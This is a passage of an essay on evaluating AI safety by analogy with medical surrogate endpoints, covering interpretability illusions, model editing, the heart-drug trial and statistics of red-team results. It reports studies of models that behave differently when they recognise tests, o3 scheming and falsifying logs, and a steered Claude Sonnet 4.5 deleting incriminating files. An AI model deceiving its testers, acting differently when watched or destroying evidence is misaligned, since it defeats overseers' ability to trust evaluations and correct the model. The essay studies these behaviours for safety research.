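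In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that the effect will be common but object to calling it an illusion. They regard it as a fact about the geometry of activations and argue that the test for it also classes sound directions as illusory. In the toy network, the third activation carries the signal, but its direction also has a disconnected part, because raising the third activation by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. With that part removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8.

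This objection is weaker than it looks because Wu and colleagues left the remaining direction at its reduced length. It gives the full 5 when rescaled to a length of 1. But the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, so we can't tell from the toy network whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 result is stronger. The patch in the unimportant layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with around 85% in their own work on another model, and they take the low figure to mean that the patch found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several parts of GPT-2 share this task, so one part can matter even if patching it alone changes few answers. They also found the effect in a second task, recalling facts, where the patches did change the answers.

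A developer may accept a direction that works through a dormant pathway because it does change the output, but would be wrong to treat it as the signal the model normally uses. A monitor that tracks such a direction could miss the behaviour whenever the model produces it through its usual pathway.

### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit it

Researchers who edit models often assume that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

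Causal tracing is a method for locating a fact in a language model. The researcher adds random noise to the subject of a sentence, so that the model can no longer complete it correctly, and then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. In one example, noise on the words "The Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring certain layers brings the right answer back, those layers appear to carry the fact.

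Hase and colleagues then used ROME, a method that edits the weights of one layer, to make GPT-J give a chosen false answer. They tried nine layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that fact and layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits did slightly worse on facts that tracing had located there, with a correlation of −0.13.

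ROME worked almost everywhere, with an average success score above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there wasn't much variation for tracing to explain. But the conclusion also held in harder tests, which used three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Erasing a fact is the closest of these tasks to unlearning, and knowing where the fact was stored hardly helped with it.

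Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit to one layer might override information from others. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention on one direction in a layer's activations, and that this intervention stops working without the part of the direction that is disconnected from the model's output. An edit can therefore also work by opening a dormant pathway in a layer that never held the fact. On either explanation, a successful edit is poor evidence that the original fact is gone.

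Hase and colleagues used short English prompts about simple facts and models no larger than GPT-J. They also think research on model internals will probably improve editing eventually. But they found that a developer who correctly locates a fact in a model may still not know where to intervene, and has to test that separately.

### Heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

Doctors learned a similar lesson, with much worse consequences. Patients who have frequent early extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats, so it was reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives.

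The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this expectation. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes patients with at least six early beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first gave them one or more of three drugs to see whether any suppressed the early beats. A drug did so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only these patients were then randomly assigned to receive either that drug or a placebo.

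After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count, according to Journal Watch, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

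A less direct outcome measure would have missed the deaths the drugs caused, because nonfatal events such as fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups. When the investigators published the final results, they had not worked out why the drugs killed people.

They continued with the third drug, moricizine, and tried to recruit patients at greater risk, who might have more to gain. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they stopped this trial early as well, because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on moricizine and a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

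### When a surrogate can stand in for the outcome

Early heartbeats served as a surrogate for death. Four months before the preliminary report appeared, Prentice (1989) had proposed a strict definition of the term in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. A measure is a surrogate only if a test for a difference between treatments on that measure is also a valid test for a difference on the true outcome.

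Prentice turned this into two conditions, which he wrote in terms of death or disease rates over time. In a simpler form, let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment must tell us nothing more about the outcome:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome:

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

Most candidate surrogates easily meet the requirement to carry information about the true outcome, but the requirement that treatment add no further information is very hard to meet. Prentice gives the example of breast cancer screening, where researchers wanted to count advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the remaining cancers almost never kill, but narrow enough that women with advanced cancer face the same risk of death whether or not they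 had been screened.

The definition also makes a surrogate specific to particular treatments. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but it would be a poor surrogate when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

WMDP scores fail Prentice's first condition when the outcome is resistance to prompt attacks. RMU and NPO left Llama-3-8B with almost the same biology score, but prompt attacks recovered far more from the NPO version, so resistance depended on the method even when the scores were nearly equal.

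When the condition fails badly enough, the result is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and people with a better surrogate have better outcomes, but the treatment still makes outcomes worse. The figures below are invented, but they produce roughly the death rates of the heart trial.

| 1,000 patients in each group | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Few early beats | 200 patients, 2 deaths (1%) | 900 patients, 63 deaths (7%) |
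| Many early beats | 800 patients, 32 deaths (4%) | 100 patients, 20 deaths (20%) |
| Total deaths | 34 | 83 |

In both groups, patients with few early heartbeats are much less likely to die. The drug moves 700 people into that category and more than doubles the number of deaths. A stronger correlation between the surrogate and the outcome could still mislead, because a treatment can raise everyone's risk and leave the correlation within each group intact.

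Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, set out how this happens. A surrogate is most likely to work when the disease does its harm entirely through the surrogate and the treatment acts only through it as well. They describe four ways in which reality can differ, and each has a parallel in AI:

- The surrogate may lie off the path from the disease to the harm. Early beats could be a symptom of a damaged heart without being what kills the patient, just as a probe may detect a doctor's writing style and not a medical danger.
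- The disease may do harm by several paths, only one of which the treatment blocks. Circuit breakers disrupted the internal states that training had covered and missed others that led to the same harmful answers.
- The treatment may work by a path that bypasses the surrogate, so that a useful treatment looks useless. A filter outside a model can stop harmful answers without changing how often the model itself refuses.
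- The treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease, as when a steering vector for JSON weakens refusal.

The heart drugs must have had harmful effects of their own. If early beats had been irrelevant, suppressing them would have left deaths about equal in the two groups.

A model can predict an outcome accurately and still misjudge a treatment's effect on it. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AI model that learns to predict heart failure from the heart's electrical signals in untreated patients. Doctors might then apply the model before and after a treatment to see whether the risk has fallen. The comparison is valid only if the treatment's effect on risk shows up in the electrical signals, and nobody can confirm this without observing outcomes in treated patients.

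The same problem arises when a developer trains a probe on an unmodified model and uses it to grade a steered one. Steering along the probe's direction automatically improves the grade, so the developer still has to test whether a good grade goes with good behaviour in the steered model.

### Whether good trials make mechanisms unnecessary

Philosophers of medicine disagree about how much a mechanism should count as evidence. In 2007, Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that a causal claim in the health sciences normally needs both evidence of difference-making, which shows that the outcome changes with the treatment, and evidence of a mechanism, which shows that some process could link the two. On this view, each kind of evidence covers a weakness of the other, because a difference may be due to chance or a badly run study, and other processes may block a mechanism or cancel its effect.

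Supporters of evidence-based medicine usually rank trials well above reasoning about mechanisms. Some philosophers, including Jeremy Howick, argue that good comparative studies can establish an effect on their own. For decades, doctors used aspirin and were right to believe it relieved pain, even though no one knew how it did so.

Defenders of the Russo–Williamson thesis reply that they ask only for evidence that some mechanism exists, which people had for aspirin long before they knew the details. They also argue that a few positive trials of a treatment such as homeopathy should persuade us much less, because no plausible process could produce the effect. Their opponents can answer that larger and better trials would expose a false result. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether we should judge trials as they are or as they would be under ideal conditions.

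The heart trial doesn't decide between them, because neither side thinks that a mechanism is enough by itself. It does show why mechanisms still matter after a trial. The *Preliminary report* stated that nobody knew whether its results applied to other patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a reassessment of one of the drugs, argues that doctors nevertheless applied them to conditions the trial didn't cover, such as stable coronary artery disease. Someone who knew exactly how the drugs killed people could judge with more confidence whether the results apply to those conditions.

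AI developers face the same problem of extrapolation, since no test covers everything users will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety methods based only on behaviour aren't robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. It also lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of studying a model's internals.

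A good outcome test should overrule any mechanism under the conditions it covered. Outside those conditions, a mechanism can be the best guide available, especially to what might go wrong. For example, someone who knows that RMU fills a model's activations with noise can predict that removing the noise will bring the knowledge back, which they couldn't predict from the model's low quiz score alone.

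### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Prentice lists the usual reasons for using a surrogate: the true outcome may be rare, slow to appear, or expensive or unpleasant to measure. These reasons are often weaker for AI. The heart trial needed 1,498 patients and ten months to compare two drugs with a placebo, and 63 people died taking the drugs. A developer can run thousands of requests through a model in an afternoon without putting anyone at risk.

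A developer can also copy a model exactly, apply the fix to one copy, and give both the same requests, whereas a doctor can't give one patient both the drug and the placebo for the same ten months. In the earlier example, harm rose from 100 to 106.3 per 10,000 requests. If the two copies received different requests, the developer would need about 410,000 for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. If both received the same requests, about 66,000 would be enough, because the developer can ignore every request that ends the same way with and without the fix. This assumes that random variation in the model's wording doesn't change the results, and that someone can reliably judge which answers cause harm.

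AI defences are harder to test than drugs because an attacker can read the paper that describes a defence and look for a way round it. Bacteria also adapt, by evolving resistance to antibiotics, but they can't plan and need many generations. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues examined looked strong until the attackers adapted. An attack success rate therefore depends as much on the attackers' skill and effort as on the defence, and it can go out of date as soon as someone publishes a better attack.

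Results also carry over less well between models than between patients. Human hearts work in much the same way, but steering against made-up answers moved one small model to the political left and another to the right. Developers replace their models within months, so they have to repeat outcome tests far more often than drug companies do. Automation makes much of this testing quick, but attacks by skilled humans still take a lot of time. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version of Anthropic's classifiers, and their tests covered only one narrow group of harms.

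## What outcome tests miss and internal evidence can show

Adding testers and time makes an outcome test stricter, but the test can still miss two problems. A model may behave well only because it recognises the test, or it may behave well on every prompt anyone tries even though a small internal change would make it behave badly.

### A safe surface over a fragile interior

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, deliberately built models that look safe but are fragile inside. They started from three small chat models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and fine-tuned a harmful copy of each. They then recorded the activations of both versions on harmful prompts at a middle layer. Subtracting the original's average from the harmful copy's gave a direction d, which they scaled to a length of 1 and used to define a fixed nudge:

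h′ = h + 0.06·ρ·d

Here ρ is the average size of the original model's activations at that layer, so the nudge is 6% as large as a typical activation vector.

Next they trained a third version, which they call dissociated, to comply with harmful requests when given the nudge, and otherwise to refuse them and stay close to the original's answers. Another part of the loss pulled the model's internal state on harmful prompts towards that of the harmful copy, even though the answer was still a refusal.

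Plain harmful requests did not reveal the change, but altering the activations or weights did. Each cell compares the original model with the dissociated one.

| Test | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain requests | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 13% → 5% |
| Harmful answers after an optimised push on the activations | 3% → 54% | 9% → 86% | 48% → 82% |
| Harmful answers after steering along the harmful direction | 0% → 96% | 8% → 83% | 17% → 88% |
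| Fine-tuning steps until 80% of answers are harmful | 10 → 5 | 16.7 → 5 | 25 → 5 |

The optimised push was as large as the nudge, but the program that searched for it did not know the nudge's direction. Random pushes of the same size produced harmful answers at most 12% of the time. Jiang and colleagues also calculated how much safety each model lost per unit of push:

score = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / [log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001]

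where S is another model's rating of how harmless an answer is, y is the answer before the push δ, and y′ is the answer after it. At the nudged layer, the median score was 2.5 to 3.1 times higher for the dissociated models, although for Qwen the difference was not statistically clear.

A probe trained to tell refusals from harmful answers also failed to distinguish the two versions. This is weaker evidence against probes than it seems, because the probe read only the activations of the answer, and the dissociated model's answer was a refusal. The abnormal state appeared earlier, at the last token of the prompt, where the probe was not applied.

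GCG, the automated string search, also exposed the dissociated Llama model by changing only the prompt. It got harmful answers to 13 of 25 requests, compared with 4 of 25 for the original model. GCG needs access to the weights to choose which strings to try, and the researchers ran it only on Llama. Still, the result suggests that the problem is fixed lists of prompts more than behavioural testing in general.

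Jiang and colleagues present their models as proof that such a gap can exist, but do not claim that ordinary training produces it. They ran the same checks on four released models with safety training, and none showed a large effect. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the clearest sign of one, complying with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a 6% push along the harmful direction, compared with 8 of 60 after a push along a random direction.

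### Fine-tuning as an outcome test

In a harmful fine-tuning test, the tester judges only the model's answers and needs no theory of what happens inside it, although Jiang and colleagues group the method with tests of a model's interior. If anyone can download the weights, some of the model's opponents will fine-tune it, so this is a harsher outcome test. The same applies to the relearning tests used on unlearned models. If a company keeps the weights private and doesn't offer fine-tuning, users can't carry out the attack, and the result is indirect evidence of how well the model's safety would survive further training or theft.

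All six models fail the harsher test. Each step used four examples, so the dissociated models failed after at most 20 examples and the original models after roughly 40 to 100. Someone who can find 20 harmful examples can probably find 100, so the difference matters little in practice for a model with downloadable weights. For a private model, unusually fast failure would be a useful warning that something had gone wrong in training.

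### Models that recognise a test

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate a when it takes a situation for a test and at rate b when it doesn't. Let t be the share of tests it recognises and f the share of real situations it mistakes for tests. The true rate of misbehaviour then exceeds the measured rate by

(t − f) × (b − a)

A model might never misbehave when it believes it is being tested, but misbehave 8% of the time when it believes it is in real use. If it recognizes 90% of tests and mistakes 20% of real use for tests, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 0.8%, while the rate in real use will be 6.4%. A test misleads only if the model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently depending on which it believes it is in.

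Models are getting better at telling evaluations from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each transcript came from a test, using 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest, and the newest model from each of three companies beat its predecessors.

These scores depend on the method. The choice of questions changed AUROC by up to 0.08. In a smaller experiment, which model wrote the real transcripts explained 11% of the variation in the answers. The models in that experiment also mistook about half of the real coding sessions for tests. If a model makes this mistake as often in ordinary use, f is high too, and its good behaviour in tests should partly carry over to ordinary use.

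A model that can tell it is being tested when asked doesn't necessarily think about it unprompted. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of test awareness in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At the best layer of each model, a direction in the activations separated real chats from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7. Some of that separation may reflect subject and style, since MASK questions don't read like ordinary chats. The models gave no verbal sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of their answers, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain one.

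The output of some frontier models refers to being tested far more often. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because its output referred so often to being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from test awareness

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an attempt to measure how much a model's good behaviour depends on recognising tests. Researchers gave 100 honeypot scenarios to Sonnet 4.5. More than 80% of the time, it commented that the situation looked like a test. It misbehaved in none of the scenarios, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%.

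The researchers then picked 14 directions that might support test awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of sentences, such as one describing the assistant as being tested and one describing it as talking to a user. Steering away from any of the 14 made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. Misbehaviour stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5% for most of them, but reached 8% to 9% for the most effective. In one run, the model deleted files that would have incriminated it. Steering away from ten random features caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model's activations doesn't by itself explain the result.

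A perfect score on 100 honeypots did not reveal this, which is a strong argument for examining a model's internals. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the 8% to 9% is the highest of 14 results and the researchers tuned the steering strength to maximize the effects without garbling the text. Steering along a direction can also have effects that its label doesn't describe, as when the JSON vector weakened Llama 2's refusals. Steering away from "fake or suspicious content" might make a model less wary of wrongdoing as well as of tests. Anthropic thinks its directions are unlikely to mix awareness with ethics in this way, but can't rule it out.

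The effect also varied between tests. In scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent, and in scenarios about financial crime it stayed at zero. A version of Sonnet 4.5 saved partway through training was more sensitive to the steering and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model in ways that don't depend on test awareness. It adds that the model need not be planning to deceive anyone, since recognising a test might remind it of its principles.

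In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

Steering away from "test awareness" may also be too crude, because models suspect different kinds of test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, had Qwen3-32B answer 55 harmful requests 500 times each. It refused 35% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 43% when it suspected a test of its abilities, and 80% when it suspected a test of its limits. Steering away from awareness reduced suspicions of an ability test from 29% to 19% of the remaining suspicions, and suspicions of a limits test from 44% to 38%. A developer could therefore report a large fall in test awareness even though much of the suspicion associated with refusal remained.

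This evidence comes from one model and from prompts chosen because they provoked a lot of suspicion. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about being tested into the model's reasoning to see whether suspicion causes the refusals, but the paper gives contradictory accounts of the effect's direction, so the correlation is better supported than the causal claim.

### Training against scheming

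Test awareness matters most when developers train a model not to scheme, that is, not to pursue aims secretly while appearing to cooperate. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of such training. The training reduced covert actions, such as falsifying records or deliberately doing badly on a test. But o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, and the researchers found that this affected how often it misbehaved. A fall in covert actions might therefore mean that a model had become more honest or that it had become better at recognising tests.

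In a follow-up with Apollo, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI traced this reasoning through o3's training. During a stage meant only to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also reasoned more about how its work might be graded or monitored, which the researchers call metagaming. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming rose in one scenario even though the reasoning stayed about the same length.

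Metagaming didn't always go with good behaviour. In one scenario, o3 learned that a high score on a test would block its deployment. Between the end of capabilities training and release, metagaming in this scenario rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another scenario, which tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model in the second scenario learned to act well for good reasons or just to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight.

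A model can stop mentioning tests in its reasoning and still behave differently in them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a program expects) more often in tests than in real use. They then removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning. The difference in behaviour remained, at 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in a smaller one.

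Training a model not to mention tests could make matters worse. OpenAI warns that penalising reasoning that mentions tests, or what a probe detects, may teach a model to avoid detection. A developer who wants to use an internal signal as evidence should avoid training against it.

### Plain probes and sparse autoencoders

Internal evidence is useful only if the tools that provide it work. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two tools for detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. One was a plain linear probe on the model's activations, and the other was a probe that could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers expected the second to do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on coincidences in the training examples.

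They trained both on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks absent from the training set. Some harmless prompts included harmful text, for instance to ask for synonyms of its key words. The plain probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of about 0.999. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse on the new prompts. Further training of the autoencoder on chats closed only about half the gap. A plain probe also did worse when applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, so the autoencoder had evidently discarded some relevant information.

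The features did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One feature responded to question marks and was among the best at separating the two classes, which led the researchers to realise that only their harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably helped the plain probe too. Smith and colleagues suspect that simpler methods would have found the same flaw.

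An AUROC of 0.999 is still a proximal measure, because the probe was tested on a fixed set of new jailbreaks and nobody tried to design prompts that would fool it. Better evidence for probes comes from Anthropic's layered classifiers, where a probe was the first stage of a system that held up well against paid attackers.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether autoencoders find the right features when those features are known in advance. The researchers made artificial 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions. Some directions appeared much more often than others, as seems to happen in real models. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the known directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth,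 TopK, recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type found 3 of the 3,200.

Missing rare features is a serious weakness, because a rare feature may be the one a safety researcher is looking for. The artificial data also favoured the autoencoders, because it really was a sum of separate directions and the researchers had set each autoencoder to find the correct number of them.

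On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose features were partly fixed at random. The random versions did about as well on standard measures, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for feature interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. However, one of these versions could still learn to some extent, because its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. That allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to the start. The comparison is stronger evidence that the standard measures are flawed than that autoencoders learn nothing.

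### The debate over pragmatic interpretability

Smith, Neel Nanda and their colleagues responded to their results by lowering the priority of fundamental research on autoencoders. Because nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check an autoencoder against, they want to judge a method by whether it helps with a task that people care about and that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They also want to compare the method with simple alternatives. This approach is called pragmatic interpretability. They argue that autoencoders should already make something new possible if they will eventually help researchers detect deception.

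Work on test awareness shows why interventions should be compared with simple alternatives. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda trained a model to write type hints when it believed it was being evaluated, and used a steering vector to make it behave as if it were deployed. *Some short prompts can still trick an eval-aware model organism* later reported that short user prompts, worded like system prompts, reduced the test behaviour to 29%, close to the 26% seen in deployment, even though the model was meant to resist such prompts. Steering was therefore less necessary than it would have seemed without the comparison.

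Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objects that detecting harmful intent was an unfair test of autoencoders. He argues that even a perfect autoencoder might not give better probes, because restricting a classifier to a few meaningful concepts won't necessarily make it generalise better. A DeepMind researcher replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that such a wide gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts. The team also changed direction because of several other failures, including attempts at unlearning. But Smith and colleagues concede they are now less sure whether even an ideal autoencoder should beat a plain probe.

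Critics also worry that researchers will learn to do well on whichever tasks the field chooses. Near-random autoencoders scored almost as well as real ones, which shows that high scores can be easy to get. But those scores mostly measured the autoencoder itself, such as how accurately it rebuilt the activations, and the pragmatic approach was meant to replace such measures. The risk of gaming is a reason to change the tasks often and keep some of them secret, and research without practical tasks is at least as vulnerable to it.

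Others argue that understanding models will become useful later. One of the DeepMind authors accepts part of this, because simple methods that explain today's models may not work on future ones. But people can use this argument to excuse any number of failures in the meantime. Marks, by contrast, thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, even rough versions should be useful already.

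Marks's disagreement with the DeepMind team is therefore mostly about which tasks to choose. A plain probe needs labelled examples, and Marks expects interpretability to help most where nobody can collect the right ones. For example, it may be hard to find data that distinguishes a model reporting its own beliefs from one reporting its user's. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. Test awareness may be a case where the right labels are unavailable, because a researcher can label a prompt as a test but can't directly label whether the model took it for one.

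## What evidence a safety claim should rest on

A testable safety claim specifies a harm, a setting and an opponent, whereas "the model is safe" is too vague to test. For example, a company might claim that people who spend up to eight hours prompting its finished product, with no other access to the model, now get a usable phishing email half as often as before. The opponent matters because the unlearning method RMU, for instance, holds up well against people who write prompts but badly against people who fine-tune the model. If a claim about RMU leaves out the opponent, readers may assume the good result applies to both groups.

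Many tests use a different setting from the one the claim is about. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues surveyed, 143 rely on single exchanges, so they can't support a claim about an agent that works through a hundred emails. Also, 170 of the benchmarks cover only risks that their designers defined in advance.

The choice of benchmark can reverse a result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model that, after fine-tuning on school maths problems, gave far fewer harmful answers than before on one benchmark and more on another. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports that the judge model and its instructions can also substantially change the reported safety. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks across set-ups, but the ranks of fine-tuned models changed. Most safety interventions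 are modest changes to a single model, so their results are probably among the less stable. A developer should therefore choose the benchmark, the judge and its instructions before seeing any results.

### Controls, attacks and side effects

Developers should compare an intervention with the simplest alternative as well as with doing nothing. For steering, that alternative is usually a sentence in the system prompt. Without this comparison, a developer might credit steering with a benefit that a prompt provides with little effort, as a safety prompt did on Phi-3 Mini.

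The test also needs a sham, an imitation of the intervention without its supposed active ingredient, like a placebo pill. Any disturbance changes some of a model's answers, and a few of the changes will look like improvements. For a steering vector, the sham is a random vector of the same length. In the medical experiment, the computed vector did no better than a random one when both were applied at low strength. To test unlearning, a developer could run the same procedure on a harmless subject, such as cookery. If the model's WMDP score falls as far as it did when the procedure targeted hazardous knowledge, the procedure is damaging the model in general.

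Attackers should know how the defence works and have time to adapt, because most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked near-perfect against fixed attacks. The results should include how long the attackers worked, how many attempts they made and what they could see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who have the weights, those who see the probabilities of possible outputs, and those who see only the finished output. A defence that withstands an afternoon of attacks from people who see only the finished output may fail quickly against someone with the weights.

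If opponents or customers can fine-tune the model, the test should cover a range of learning rates and numbers of steps, because a defence such as TAR can look robust at one setting and fail at another. The developer should repeat the run that gave the worst result, to check that it wasn't a fluke, and then report that result.

Side effects should be measured in the same units as benefits, because ordinary tasks far outnumber attacks. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying each failure rate on a benchmark by how often such requests occur in real use. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of one benchmark's prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of those about hate. In a collection of public chats, these subjects made up 0.05% and 0.14% of requests. That gives about 11 and 69 harmful answers per million requests, if the model fails as often on real requests as on the benchmark. A developer can count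 needless refusals per million in the same way. Someone still has to decide, preferably before seeing the results, how many needless refusals are acceptable to prevent one crime.

Finally, people who didn't build the method should test it. Its inventors make dozens of small choices during testing and have a reason to stop once the results look good. Outsiders also need the raw counts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials.

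### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a tester sends a model 520 harmful prompts, the number in the widely used benchmark AdvBench, and gets no harmful answers. This result is more reassuring the more often an unsafe model would have given harmful answers.

Kaur compares two possibilities, that the model does harm at a rate p or at half that rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − p/2)ⁿ in the second. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a clean result changes the odds of the higher rate:

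ratio = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

To bring this ratio down to a target t, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(t) / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]

If t is 0.5, for instance, a clean result halves the odds of the higher rate. The table lists the number of clean trials required.

| Effect on the odds of the higher rate | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved (t = 0.5) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Cut tenfold (t = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
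| Cut a hundredfold (t = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

So 520 clean trials are good evidence if p is 1%, but if p is 0.1%, they give a likelihood ratio of only 0.77. In that case, someone who began by thinking the two rates being compared were equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance.

Even at the lower rate of 0.5%, a model would give at least one harmful answer in 458 trials about 90% of the time. Each harmful answer is about twice as likely under the higher rate, so it roughly doubles the odds that the higher rate is the true one. Testers should therefore decide in advance what they will conclude from one or two failures.

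A test that finds no harm also sets an upper limit on the harm rate. By the rule of three, which Kaur takes from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, n independent trials without harm give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. For 520 trials, the limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A product that answers a million such requests could still do harm thousands of times.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but benchmark prompts often aren't. Many are rewordings of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. If prompts come in groups of m and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, n prompts carry about as much information as n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones.

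Each attempt by an adaptive attacker depends on the last, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, regardless of the number of prompts. One campaign can still be strong evidence. Suppose a team of attackers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to one-ninth of their previous value, because (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. But if the team would break an acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself make an attack a good test.

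To estimate the first figure, testers need a positive control, a model they know is unsafe and that the same attackers try to break. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often attacks on them succeed.

Comparing the harm rates of two versions of a model takes many more trials than setting an upper bound on the harm rate of one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

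### When a quicker measure can replace the test

A company that changes its product every week can't hire attackers to test every change. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) studies when a quick automated score can replace an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the outcomes.

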